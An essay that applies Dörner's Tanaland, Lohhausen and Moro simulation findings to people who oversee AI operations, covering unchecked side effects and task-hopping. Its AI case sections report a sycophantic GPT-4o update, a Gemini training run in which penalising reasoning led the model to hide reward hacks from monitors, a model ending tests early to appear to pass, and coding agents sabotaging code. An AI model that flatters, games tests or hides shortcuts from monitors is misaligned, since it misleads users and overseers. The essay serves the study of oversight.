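# Failure patterns in the Lohhausen and Tanaland simulations, and which of them to expect in people who oversee AI operations

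## The two simulations and how their participants fared

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began putting people in charge of simulated places. Tanaland was a farming region in Africa, and Lohhausen was a small town in Central Europe. Each participant governed one of them for ten simulated years while the researchers recorded what the participant asked, thought and decided. Many participants meant well but did badly, and they failed in similar enough ways that Dörner's group could draw up a catalogue of typical errors.

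Psychologists call such simulations microworlds. A participant governs a computer model of a town, region or firm while researchers observe. The field that grew up around them is called complex problem solving. Dörner had politicians and managers in mind, but people who oversee AI systems, such as a team of software agents that handles a company's orders day and night, also steer something large and only partly visible, mostly by giving instructions and reading reports. Whether they will make the same errors as the mayors of Lohhausen is an open question.

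### Why simulated places

Until then, psychologists who studied problem solving had mostly given people puzzles. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) gives the example of a matchstick sum, in which a person has to make the false equation IV = III + III true by moving one match, giving VI = III + III. The starting point and the goal are clear, and nothing changes until the person moves a match. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs has to be moved from one peg to another, one disc at a time. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) attributes the turn to simulations partly to critics who found such tasks too simple, too transparent and too static to stand in for economic or political problems.

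The timing was probably no accident either. The first studies came soon after *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and during the years of the oil crisis. Funke (2004) recalls in *Komplexes Problemlösen* that people in the West were then learning that growth and the use of raw materials could not go on unchecked. Dörner described a more general worry in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in January 1983. He said that people had surrounded themselves with a network of traffic systems, markets and computers, in which things that had been unrelated a century earlier now interacted. Humans, he said, have an admirable long-term memory but can take in and process only a little new information at a time. He wanted to know what happens to thinking when a fast-changing and opaque situation requires people to process a lot of new information.

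Dörner considered the obvious ways to study politicians and found none of them satisfactory. Politicians do not want psychologists watching them at work, and their biographies have gaps or distort the facts. Letters to newspapers show mainly that many readers think they could do the politicians' job much better if given the chance. So Dörner's group let people try the job in a simulation.

Dörner reports that the participants became absorbed in their roles and reacted to events in the simulation with anger, grief and joy. This is some reason to think that they behaved much as they would in a real post, although failure had no real consequences for them.

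### What makes such a task hard

Funke lists five features that set these tasks apart from puzzles. They are easiest to grasp through his everyday examples.

The most obvious source of complexity is the number of variables. A printer is more complex than a ballpoint pen because it has more parts. But a printer with 100 parts is also harder to understand than a jigsaw with 100 pieces, because the printer's parts act on one another. When variables are connected in this way, a person who changes one also changes others, and so has to anticipate side effects as well as reduce a mass of information to what matters.

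The situation also changes by itself. Funke's example is the slow rise of the sea, which people in Western countries hardly notice at first but which will soon flood low-lying islands in Micronesia. Decision-makers therefore have to forecast where the situation is heading and keep checking their decisions long after making them. Part of the situation also stays hidden. The head of a disaster response rarely knows everything about conditions on the ground but must still decide quickly, and so needs a systematic way to find out what is worth knowing.

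Finally, there are several goals to pursue at once, which psychologists call polytely. A government that reforms its health system, for example, wants to save money without depriving poor patients of treatment they need. Such goals conflict, and they are often vague as well. Dörner observed that they tend to be comparatives, such as making a housing estate more liveable or a software package more user-friendly. He considered this a sure sign that people do not know exactly what they want. They have to work that out before they can plan anything, and many participants never did so.

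Funke notes that two features on the list, hidden information and multiple goals, also occur in quite simple tasks. He therefore regards the other two, the connections between variables and their change over time, as the real marks of a complex problem. These are also the features that researchers most need a computer to study. Funke concludes that a person mainly has to work out what is connected with what and estimate how it will develop, and participants in the Tanaland simulation did not do either well enough.

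### Tanaland

The Tanaland experiment came first. Dörner and Reither (1978), in *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen*, asked a small group of people to improve the lives of Tanaland's inhabitants and the state of the region as a whole. The participants had the powers of a dictator. They could fertilise fields and orchards, irrigate the land, build dams, roads and power stations, or improve medical care. They planned six times over the ten simulated years. Each time, they could see the effects of their earlier measures and change or cancel them.

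*The Logic of Failure*, Dörner's later account of the experiment for general readers, describes the typical course of events. Participants brought in artificial fertiliser, and the food supply grew. They improved medical care, so fewer people died, more children were born and life expectancy rose. Everything went well through the first three planning sessions, but trouble was already under way because the growing population needed more food every year and the land could not keep up. Famine typically broke out in about the 88th month, more than seven years after the start.

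Participants could fail this way without making a stupid decision. Fertiliser does raise harvests and medicine does save lives, and each measure did what the participant wanted. The participants failed to see where the measures would lead when combined over seven years. They had several opportunities to notice, but the good early results may well have made them feel less need to look for problems.

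The experiment shows that full powers and repeated chances to correct a policy are not enough to prevent a disaster that builds up slowly. It used a small group and a single simulated region, so it cannot establish how often people fail like this.

### Lohhausen

For Lohhausen the researchers built something much larger and closer to home. Dörner, Kreuzig, Reither and Stäudel published the study as a book in 1983. Forty-eight participants, whom the researchers had divided into groups with different training, each served as mayor for ten simulated years. They were students, with no special knowledge of running a town. More than 2,000 variables described the place, most of them tied to others, and Buchner gives the time that each participant had as eight sessions of two hours. (Dörner and Funke speak of ten hours in all, which does not fit. Either figure is far too short for anyone to get to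 know 2,000 variables.)

The mayor could influence working conditions, taxes, housing policy, leisure facilities and much else. The researchers deliberately kept the goal vague, saying only that the town should prosper in the future. Their briefing mixed large and small problems: many young people had no work, the swimming pool needed new tiles, and transport links to the surrounding area were poor. The researchers did not tell participants which problems mattered most or give them a list of possible measures.

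Participants worked only through the experimenter. They asked for the information they thought important, and the experimenter answered at the same level of detail, so a general question got a general answer. They then announced their measures, the experimenter entered them into the computer, and the simulation advanced. A participant could govern Lohhausen for years without learning about a problem there if they never asked about it.

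Dörner illustrates the range of results with two participants, code-named "Konrad" and "Marcus". He plots five measures for each over the 120 months: the town's capital, its production, the satisfaction of the inhabitants, the number of people looking for housing and the number out of work. Konrad did well and Marcus did not. Both had the same town, powers and amount of time, so the difference must come from what they did. However, the five measures reflect the researchers' interpretation of "prosper", and a mayor who understood the word differently might have scored poorly while doing roughly what he set out to do.

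On the whole, the town of Lohhausen fared better than the African region of Tanaland. *Die Logik des Misslingens*, the German original of Dörner's popular book, has chapter headings that refer to the "lamentable fate" of Tanaland and the "not quite so lamentable" fate of Lohhausen. The English edition, *The Logic of Failure*, renames Lohhausen "Greenvale".

### How the researchers compared good and poor participants

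A psychologist can see from curves for capital and unemployment that a mayor failed, but can learn very little about why. The group therefore recorded the sessions on audio or video tape, including the participants' questions and reflections as well as their decisions. The researchers then used the tapes to work out how often particular elements occurred, how likely one was to follow another, and whether any recurred at regular intervals.

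They then compared the most successful participants with the least successful. At first the two groups asked questions in much the same way. Later the successful mayors came to ask fewer but more detailed questions. Dörner mentions that a successful participant who asked how many apprentices had no training place, and was told "353", tended to repeat the answer in other words, such as "so, 353 school leavers without a place". Unsuccessful participants did this less. The successful ones also stopped more often to consider how they were working and whether it suited the problem.

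The successful mayors also made more decisions, both overall and for each goal. To relieve a housing shortage, for instance, they would support the main measure, building, with others, such as finding the money for it. They tended to save their decisions for the end of a session, while unsuccessful mayors made largely unrelated decisions throughout.

Dörner compared mayors at the extremes to show the range of behaviour vividly. The comparison does this, but it also makes the gap look clearer than it would if the middling mayors were included. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Dörner attributes the bad results to bad habits of thought, but a mayor whose town is already in decline has more to react to, and might well make scattered decisions for that reason. Dörner also held that neither intelligence nor a particular education explained who did well, but other psychologists have disputed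 this.

### Moro, Choco Fine and WinFire

Dörner kept working with simulations for decades, and many of the most detailed descriptions of individual errors come from a much later study, *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022). It drew on three microworlds that are hard for different reasons.

| Simulation | Participant's role | Variables | Possible actions | Playing time | Main difficulty |
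|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moro | Development aid worker | 65 | 25 | 1–2 hours | Hidden connections and delayed effects |
| Choco Fine | Head of a chocolate company | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | 1–2 hours | Too much information |
| WinFire | Fire-fighting commander | 30 | 7 commands for each unit | 15 minutes | Speed, and fires that start in unknown places |

In Moro, the participant spends up to 20 simulated years with a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads at the southern edge of the Sahel, who live on millet and cattle. People, millet, cattle, pasture and water all depend on one another. Wells that draw too much water lower the groundwater, and a herd that grows too large can ruin the pasture for good, but both kinds of damage happen slowly. The participant has a loan to spend, must ask a facilitator for information and, as in Lohhausen, has to think up measures rather than choose them from a list.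 Choco Fine is a business game set in Vienna, where the company makes eight kinds of chocolate and competes with five other manufacturers across 23 city districts. The participant sits at the computer with tables of sales, costs and customer opinions, which can easily become overwhelming. WinFire has hardly any tables. The participant sends fire engines and helicopters around a map of forest and small towns while the wind changes and new fires break out.

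Popular accounts of Dörner's work sometimes confuse Moro with Tanaland. The two are easy to mix up because both are set in Africa, both can end in famine, and some of Tanaland's inhabitants are herders called Moros. But participants in Tanaland had dictatorial powers for ten years, while a participant in Moro plays an aid worker who has a loan and, in the standard version, twenty years.

The players of these games were more varied than the Lohhausen students. Seventy-five were German and Austrian managers on training courses, who worked on Moro, Choco Fine or both. Another 535 were students in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States, who each played WinFire alone while thinking aloud. A further 58 German and 56 American students worked individually on Moro.

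Dörner and Güss compare their approach to an ethnographer's. They watched, took notes, and identified 24 errors, which they sorted by stage of problem solving and illustrated with one case each. They did not report how frequent the errors were, or whether managers made fewer of them than students. A scene from one of these sessions is therefore good evidence of what an error looks like and how people come to make it, but no evidence of how many people do.

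### Operators, auditors and five ways to fail

An AI operation is a continuing activity in which AI systems make many of the decisions, such as a deployed model that answers customers or a team of software agents that maintains a company's code. An operator runs the operation and can change it, for example by rewriting the agents' instructions or switching some of them off. An auditor examines the operation and reports on it without changing it. "Overseer" covers both. The participants in Tanaland and Lohhausen were all in the operator's position. None of them inspected a place that someone else was running, so applying the results to auditors takes an extra step of argument.

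Five of the failures in Dörner's catalogue seem especially relevant to overseers. Unchecked side effects are immediate or delayed changes that a measure causes in something other than its target, and that the person responsible never looks for. Thematic vagabonding is moving from problem to problem without finishing any, usually when the current one proves difficult. Encapsulation is withdrawing into a small, manageable part of the problem and leaving the main problem untreated. Ad hoc overcorrection is an unplanned correction that is too large for the fault or comes before the last one has had time to work. Failure to form hypotheses means acting without any testable assumption about what causes what in the system, or having one and never looking for evidence that could refute it.

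## Unchecked side effects

In a connected system, almost every measure changes more than its target. The psychologist Schaub, in *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen*, compares such a system to a spring mattress, which wobbles in many places when pressed in one. It is a mistake to leave side effects unchecked, but not necessarily to cause them, since some are welcome. People leave them unchecked in three ways that are easy to confuse.

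### Not asking, not looking and ignoring delay

People often launch a measure without asking what else it will change. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's popular book, give the example of someone who wants to stop insects from eating crops and also wants the local ecosystem to survive. Because the ecosystem is currently healthy, the person doesn't think to list its survival as a goal, and so doesn't consider how insecticide might harm it. Dörner and Güss observed a participant in the fire-fighting game WinFire who let the mayor's house burn because the mayor did nothing for the people. The whole town burned down and the fire spread to the forest next to it, though the participant could have foreseen with a moment's thought that the fire would spread to neighbouring houses.

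Ballistic action means launching a measure and then neither checking nor adjusting it, as if it were a cannonball in flight. Schaub points out that people can steer most of their decisions, unlike cannonballs, if they keep track of them. He adds that many decisions never reach the people who should carry them out, or reach them in a different form, which matters in any large organisation. The person who made the decision has forgotten it by then, and hears of the problem late or never. So someone who acts ballistically may not know whether the measure was carried out.

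Other people know how two things are connected but ignore delay, treating the present state as if it would last. One team in Moro, the simulation of a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel, discussed whether to extend the pasture but dropped the idea after working out that the existing land fed the existing cattle. The team knew that cattle eat grass but did not consider that the herd might grow through breeding or purchases. Schaub mentions a related tendency to extend trends in a straight line even when they are exponential, which leads people to badly underestimate how large a growing quantity will become.

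A person can avoid one of these failures and still commit another. Someone may think hard about what a measure will disturb but never check the result. Someone else may check after a year and correctly find no damage, because the damage will take five years to appear.

None of this applies to a side effect that nobody could have foreseen. Schaub counts a failure to achieve an intended result as an error only if chance or an unpredictable event did not cause it. In an example from Dörner and Güss, someone takes up jogging to protect their heart, steps in a hole and needs foot surgery, but the decision to jog was still sound. Dörner and Güss also warn that after a disaster, the strategy that led to it looks obviously wrong, although it may not have looked wrong at the time. A fair test is whether a competent person could have named the side effect beforehand, using what they knew or could have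 found out by asking.

However, this excuse applies only to the failure to predict. A person who could not have foreseen an effect can still look for it afterwards, and the less they can predict, the more reason they have to look. Schaub recommends monitoring even parts of the situation that seem unrelated to the current priority. Nobody can watch everything in a town with 2,000 variables, so it matters to ask about side effects beforehand, even when the answers are uncertain. Schaub mentions an advertising campaign that changes how the company's own staff feel about their employer. Managers who have never considered that possibility are unlikely to notice it when it happens.

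### Wells, flies and grass

The clearest case in Dörner and Güss's collection comes from a Moro team that began without discussing goals or strategy. The briefing mentioned a water shortage and an increase in tsetse flies, which endanger the cattle. The team dealt with both problems directly, by drilling deep wells and hiring a company to spray insecticide.

Both measures worked, and the herd grew because the cattle had more to drink and the flies did them less harm. The larger herd needed more grass, which neither measure provided. The cattle ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation, which could not recover, so the tribe had less and less to feed them.

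Thirst and disease had, in effect, kept the herd small enough for the pasture. They were cruel limits, and the team had good reason to remove them, but afterwards only the supply of grass limited the herd. Each measure alone might have done less damage, but together they made the herd grow more.

The team clearly failed to ask beforehand. Anyone can work out that more cattle eat more grass, and the team could have asked the facilitator about the herd, since participants can request the values of 45 variables, from cattle numbers to the groundwater level. The team also ignored delay, since the first result, a larger herd, looked like success. They may also have acted ballistically, but Dörner and Güss do not report whether anyone looked at the pasture in the meantime.

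The simulation is not designed to warn the team early. It produces alarm messages and complaints, which the facilitator reads out, but only when the situation has deteriorated considerably or the Moros have something to complain about. A team that waits for these messages instead of checking for side effects itself will learn of irreversible damage too late to prevent it.

Even when people check the effect of a measure, they can misread it. Another Moro team sprayed against the tsetse fly and found that the count had gone from about 30,000 to 30,500, so the team concluded that the insecticide was useless and stopped paying for it. The fly population then rose, with catastrophic consequences for the cattle, because the insecticide had been keeping it stable. The team had compared the count with the previous year's, when it should have compared it with what the count would have been without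 spraying. This mistake came from a wrong idea of what was driving the numbers, which is a separate failure. Schaub explains that this comparison is difficult outside a simulation because measures often take a long time to show any effect, and by then so many other influences have acted on the same variable that it is hard to isolate one's own.

### The campaign nobody followed up

People can act ballistically without being hasty. A third Moro team planned a detailed campaign to change the tribe's diet and spent a lot of money on it, including on nutrition specialists. The campaign had a big effect, and the Moros ate less beef. But in the following simulated year, the team had turned to the tribe's other problems and did not analyse the result.

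The case is unusual because the team missed a good effect. With less demand for beef, they could have sold more cattle, which would have helped them because they were working with a loan. Not checking is a failure even when it leads to no disaster. The case also shows that ballistic action is broader than neglect of side effects, because the team checked neither the spare cattle, which were a side effect, nor whether people ate less beef, which was presumably the campaign's aim.

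Dörner and Güss count only the lost sales, but a successful nutrition campaign could in principle do worse harm. Cattle that are neither eaten nor sold keep grazing, which could ruin the pasture, as happened with the wells. The team could not have foreseen this because it never found out that the campaign had worked.

Schaub says that after taking any action, people should check whether it succeeded and what else has changed, including changes that happened on their own. He holds that people typically do the first check badly, for instance by looking for reasons for success but not for failure, and often skip the second. He gives no frequencies, so this is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measured rate.

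### Supporting measures in Lohhausen

The team could have dug the wells and also sold the extra cattle each year, which would have protected the grass and brought in money. The successful mayors of Lohhausen tended to combine measures in a similar way. For example, they supported a building programme by also arranging the finance, while the unsuccessful mayors made decisions in isolation. Dörner adds that the successful mayors worked in more areas at once.

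This result shows that successful mayors thought about a measure as part of something larger, which a person has to do first in order to see its side effects. It doesn't prove that they foresaw those effects. Dörner counted decisions, in total and for each intention, and a mayor may make several decisions about housing without considering what housing does to the rest of the town. Arranging the finance, for example, is necessary for building but doesn't deal with anything the building might disturb.

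Taking more measures is not enough, because every supporting measure has side effects of its own. The team with the wells had already combined two measures that strengthened each other, but it lacked one to counteract their effects. Someone who has never asked what the main measure will disturb can find a useful supporting measure only by luck.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

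This kind of training uses reward signals, which are scores the model is trained to increase. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers and made several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is much like what happened in Moro, where two improvements together removed the limits on the herd.

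Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were uneasy about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

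OpenAI asked plenty of questions about what the update might change, but its main failure was not asking beforehand whether a model that learns from users' approval would become too agreeable. This was foreseeable, since people tend to approve of those who agree with them, and OpenAI already knew of the risk. The company watched what happened after the release and reversed the update within days, so the episode was not ballistic, and OpenAI did much better in this respect than most of the Moro teams.

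Delay played a smaller part. OpenAI said in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record how an answer feels in the moment, so they miss cases where the answer encouraged someone to do something they regretted a month later. Short trials that ask which version users prefer miss these cases too.

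An auditor could have caught this without predicting sycophancy. The documents for the release would have shown a new reward signal, a remark from expert testers that something was off, and no test that could confirm or dismiss the remark. An auditor who asked which tests would have come out badly if the model had become too agreeable would have learned that none would. Testers may often feel a vague unease that turns out to be unfounded, and an auditor who held up a release each time would soon lose the patience of the people running it. But asking for one more test is much less disruptive than refusing the release.

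### Google's misapplied penalty

The second case concerns a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut without really doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run.

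Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. During training, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, because hacking-related terms there became 61% less frequent.

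Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, mentioning 89 in its reasoning and leaving out 11. If 26% more of the telltale features means 26% more shortcuts, it would have taken 126 on the same number of tasks at the end, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. By this rough calculation, mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore exaggerates the drop in mentioned shortcuts, and an observer can't infer from it how many shortcuts the model took.

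Google also had a comparison, which the team with the tsetse flies lacked. In a similar run, after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the talk disappear. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts during training anyway, and the passage Cheng quotes gives no comparison for that figure.

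The side effect was serious because it made the model's reasoning less useful for finding other problems. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended its tests early so as to appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model's reasoning during training, the model used such tricks less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned them in its reasoning. Google's side effect was therefore foreseeable in 2026. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

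Nobody at Google chose to penalise the reasoning, so nobody had an occasion to ask what such a penalty would do. But someone could have asked earlier what exactly the penalty would act on. Schaub points out that the people at the controls often take the blame for errors that began in the design of a system, so it would be too simple to blame whoever was watching the run. Google did eventually examine both the solutions and the reasoning, so the case is not ballistic, but it analysed a run that already existed. The damage had built up gradually over the training, and a check at the very beginning would have found little wrong.

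An auditor could have caught the accident most easily by checking whether the part of the training set-up that assigned the penalty could read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning itself would have misled the auditor, because it seemed to show an improvement. To find the problem from the model's output, an auditor would have had to sample it at several points during the run, each time identifying shortcuts in the solutions first and then checking how many of them the reasoning mentioned.

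Even this depends on somebody having developed a suitable test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. To establish that the penalty was the cause, an auditor would also have needed the comparison run, which the auditor can request but the operator has to carry out.

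## Thematic vagabonding: moving on before a problem is solved

A thematic vagabond may look carefully for side effects but still fail because they never stay with one problem long enough to solve it. A mayor of Lohhausen might start on the shortage of training places, find that local firms have none to offer, switch to the swimming pool, get stuck on the cost of the tiles, and move on to the transport links. After a few sessions, the mayor has worked on many of the town's problems without solving any of them.

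The term applies only when a person changes topics quickly because the current one is proving difficult, not because another has become more important. A recording of the session shows how often the topic changed, but it is much harder to tell why, and this causes most of the problems with the concept.

### Difficulty and distraction

Schaub describes the pattern in two ways that do not quite match. In one passage, people choose a task because they expect to manage it, drop it when it proves harder than they thought, and take the next one that looks manageable. In another, where difficulty plays no particular part, a planner working on measure A gets distracted and starts on B, then has an idea for C, then realises that C needs D first and that D needs B.

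Thematic vagabonding is more useful as a narrower term for leaving a topic because it is difficult. Schaub already uses "slipped transitions" for dropping a topic whenever new information arrives. The two faults also need different treatment, because fewer interruptions would help someone who is easily distracted but would do little for someone who leaves whenever the work gets hard.

Schaub notes that the activity involved in thematic vagabonding creates an illusion of competence, both for other people and for the person responsible. Dörner thought that people vagabond, or do the apparent opposite and retreat into a manageable detail, because they think they are unlikely to succeed.

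### The repair-service principle

Some people change topics because they never worked out what they wanted. They follow what Dörner called the repair-service principle, working on the most conspicuous fault until a more conspicuous one appears. He traced this to comparative goals, such as "more liveable", that people never make specific.

A mayor who wants to make the town more liveable can serve that goal by retiling the pool, creating jobs or improving transport. The goal gives no reason to finish one of these before starting another, so the mayor turns to whatever people complain about most loudly. If the mayor had decided that "more liveable" meant, above all, a training place for every school leaver within three years, the complaints about the pool could wait.

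Schaub points out that the principle also leads people to miss faults that are only beginning to show. In Tanaland, a repair service would have found nothing to repair until the famine broke out.

Repair-service behaviour and vagabonding both leave work half-finished in much the same way. Someone who follows the repair-service principle will abandon a task that is going well if a more noticeable problem turns up, whereas a vagabond leaves a task that is going badly even when nothing else is pressing. In practice the two probably mix, since a person who is stuck will often welcome a loud complaint about something else. Repair-service behaviour is not always a mistake. Schaub quotes Dörner's concession that people who cannot make their goals concrete do better to muddle through than to do nothing.

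### How the researchers measured it in Lohhausen

To measure how steadily the mayors worked, Dörner looked at how each mayor's decisions were spread across the areas of town policy. He correlated the spread in each session with the spread in the next, which gave seven correlations over the eight sessions.

A hypothetical mayor makes five decisions about housing, three about jobs, one about taxes and one about leisure. If the mayor makes four, four, one and one in the next session, the correlation between the two sessions is about 0.9. If the mayor instead makes one, five, three and one, the correlation is about −0.1, even though the mayor has again made ten decisions in the same four areas.

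Correlations were relatively high for the good participants and low for the poor ones. Dörner said that the good participants changed their areas of decision only moderately, while the poor ones switched constantly and set no clear priorities. A mayor who spreads decisions over ten areas will still have a high correlation if they spread them in a similar way next time.

The measure captures instability but not the reasons for it. A mayor who solves the housing problem and then turns to jobs gets a low score for that step, while one who spends all eight sessions on something trivial gets a high score. Dörner attributed the low correlations to poor clarification of goals, which fits the repair-service principle better than it fits flight from difficulty.

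Dörner also drew diagrams from the recordings, which show an hour of a session as a line. Each horizontal stroke shows the time spent on one topic, and branches below it show how far the participant went into detail and when they returned to the main topic. One participant stays with a topic for long stretches and returns to it after digressing, while the other changes topics rapidly or gets caught in details. He chose the two as typical cases, so the diagrams show what the behaviour looks like but not how common it was. Unlike the correlations, they distinguish a person who leaves a topic for good from one who leaves and comes back.

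Lohhausen provides less evidence about motives. Dörner reports that participants who performed poorly were significantly more prone to aggressive reactions and to flight, and elsewhere he counts changing the problem area as a form of flight. But in the experiment he mostly describes participants fleeing in other ways, by developing headaches, missing appointments or debating the purpose of the study. It is therefore unclear how far changes of topic contributed to the result.

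### Triage, rotation and changed priorities

Changing topics quickly can be right. In the fire-fighting game WinFire, Dörner and Güss watched a participant put all their resources into one fire while two others spread towards the nearby cities. They call this a single-focus strategy and count it among their 24 errors, which do not include thematic vagabonding.

A commander who leaves one fire for another that threatens a town is doing triage. To tell this from vagabonding, an observer needs to know the state of both fires when the commander switched and, ideally, the priorities the commander set beforehand, such as people before houses and houses before forest. With that ranking, the observer can recognize the mistake if the commander left the more dangerous fire because it would not go out. The observer can also recognize the repair-service principle, where a commander fights the fire with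 the tallest flames on the screen even though it may be nowhere near a town.

Planned rotation is easier to recognise because the changes of topic follow a timetable written in advance. An operator who gives each of five projects one morning a week changes topic daily, but does so when the morning ends, whether the work is going well or badly. In thematic vagabonding, the changes would cluster after setbacks. However, an operator could keep to the timetable and still avoid the difficult work, for example by spending every Thursday morning tidying the hardest project's folders.

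The hardest case is a manager who drops a difficult task because new evidence has made it unimportant. Suppose a team has struggled for a month to make an agent handle refunds in a foreign currency, and the manager then learns the company is leaving that market. Dropping the task would be sensible even if the work were going well. The record should therefore contain the evidence, its date, and the goal the task was meant to serve.

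Even a well-recorded reason for dropping a task may not be the real one, because someone who wants to drop a task will look harder for reasons to do so. An observer can check whether the manager applied the same evidence to easier tasks. If two other projects that served the abandoned market are still running, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

### People who direct several coding agents

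The closest evidence from AI operations concerns software developers who run several coding agents at once. These agents are programs that write code and carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at their own research organisation for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time. They tended to start another session because they were waiting for the first, and they most consistently missed agents' errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate answer. One developer returned to a window and could not remember what they had told the agent to do.

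Long and colleagues then ran an experiment with 16 developers. Beforehand, 11 said they missed changes in their agents' status, and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with an ordinary coding assistant and another 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks with ParallelPilot, a tool that plans the work and shows the state of every agent on a dashboard. Eight developers finished all six tasks with the ordinary assistant, and 14 finished all six with ParallelPilot.

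In the survey, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they felt they were switching context instead of making progress, which is close to vagabonding. The average was 3.81 without the tool and 2.25 with it, even though participants ran more agents at once when they had the tool (3.25 at the peak, against 2.31). Because a dashboard does not make a hard task much easier, the improvement suggests that people had been losing track of their agents more than avoiding difficulty. But the tasks were short and nobody had to review the code, so the experiment could not show whether people abandon reviews halfway.

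Other studies also point to causes besides difficulty. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 11 of 12 people who worked with agents said they turned to another work task while the agent was running, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. They often spent longer on the other activity than they had intended. They left because they had to wait and could not tell how long.

They may then fail to return because they have forgotten the task. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about displays for voice assistants, summarises older research in which people often needed many minutes to return to a task after an alert. On one account, people gradually forget a suspended goal while their attention is elsewhere, and cues in their surroundings help them remember it. A forgotten task looks the same in a log as one the operator is avoiding.

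Unfinished checks are common too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. But some missing reviews may be deliberate. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) handed more of their reviewing to agents than of any other part of supervision, and carefully set up the agents that did it.

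People also miss faults without switching between problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent, ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Long and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

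That last figure is about single warnings. For a continuous stream of alerts, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. This is plausible, but it comes from a risk analysis, not a measurement. It is also nearly the opposite of vagabonding, because the reviewers keep reviewing but stop thinking.

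None of these studies separates vagabonding from ordinary task switching, and the usual methods could not do so. *Evolving with AI* (2026) draws on two years of developers' logs and counts a switch each time a developer activates the window of the programming environment. This count does not show why the developer had left. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts screen recordings into 14 activities, with separate entries for events such as rejecting a change or starting another chat. Its scheme could show that someone rejected an agent's work and then opened a new chat, but not whether they were giving up or trying a better approach.

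A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could repeat the experiment with six tasks, one of them both the most important and much harder than it looks, and ask participants why whenever they leave that task.

### What an audit would find

An auditor who suspects an operator of vagabonding could start with a list of the tasks the operator opened but never closed. A long list is weak evidence, so the auditor would then check whether the operator switched tasks more often soon after a setback, such as a failed test, than at other times. The auditor would also check what the operator switched to, how high a priority it was that day, and whether the operator ever returned to the unfinished task.

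Suppose the operator left 40 tasks in a month, 30 of them within ten minutes of a failed test. The operator may have been avoiding the problems, or may have had nothing to do while the agent repaired its work. An operator who is only waiting will normally return. If they returned to just five of the 30, the auditor still has to rule out forgetting, and could have someone remind the operator of the open tasks. People who forgot will mostly resume, while people who are avoiding a task will tend to find something else to do.

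The auditor may not have the records for this. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) studied the audit trails of coding agents across several projects, but for three of them it had no transcripts of the main agent's sessions. Without transcripts, an auditor can see that a review took place but not the exchange that led to a switch. Operators could supply most of the missing information by writing one line whenever they leave a task unfinished, giving its state, the reason for leaving and the date they will look at it again.

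Auditors can fall into thematic vagabonding too. An auditor might begin with the agents' access rights, find the permission files confusing, turn to the incident reports, find that half of them lack a stated cause, and move on to staff training. The final report would cover all three subjects without reaching a conclusion on any of them. Readers could easily mistake it for a thorough report, because they expect an audit to cover a lot of ground. An auditor who had planned to sample many areas lightly would produce a similar table of contents. To tell the two apart, readers need the audit plan, with the questions the auditor set out to answer, and a list of those that remain open.

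Sometimes an auditor has to leave a question open because the operator has not handed over the logs. Moving on is then reasonable, as long as the auditor states in the report which question is unanswered and which logs are missing.

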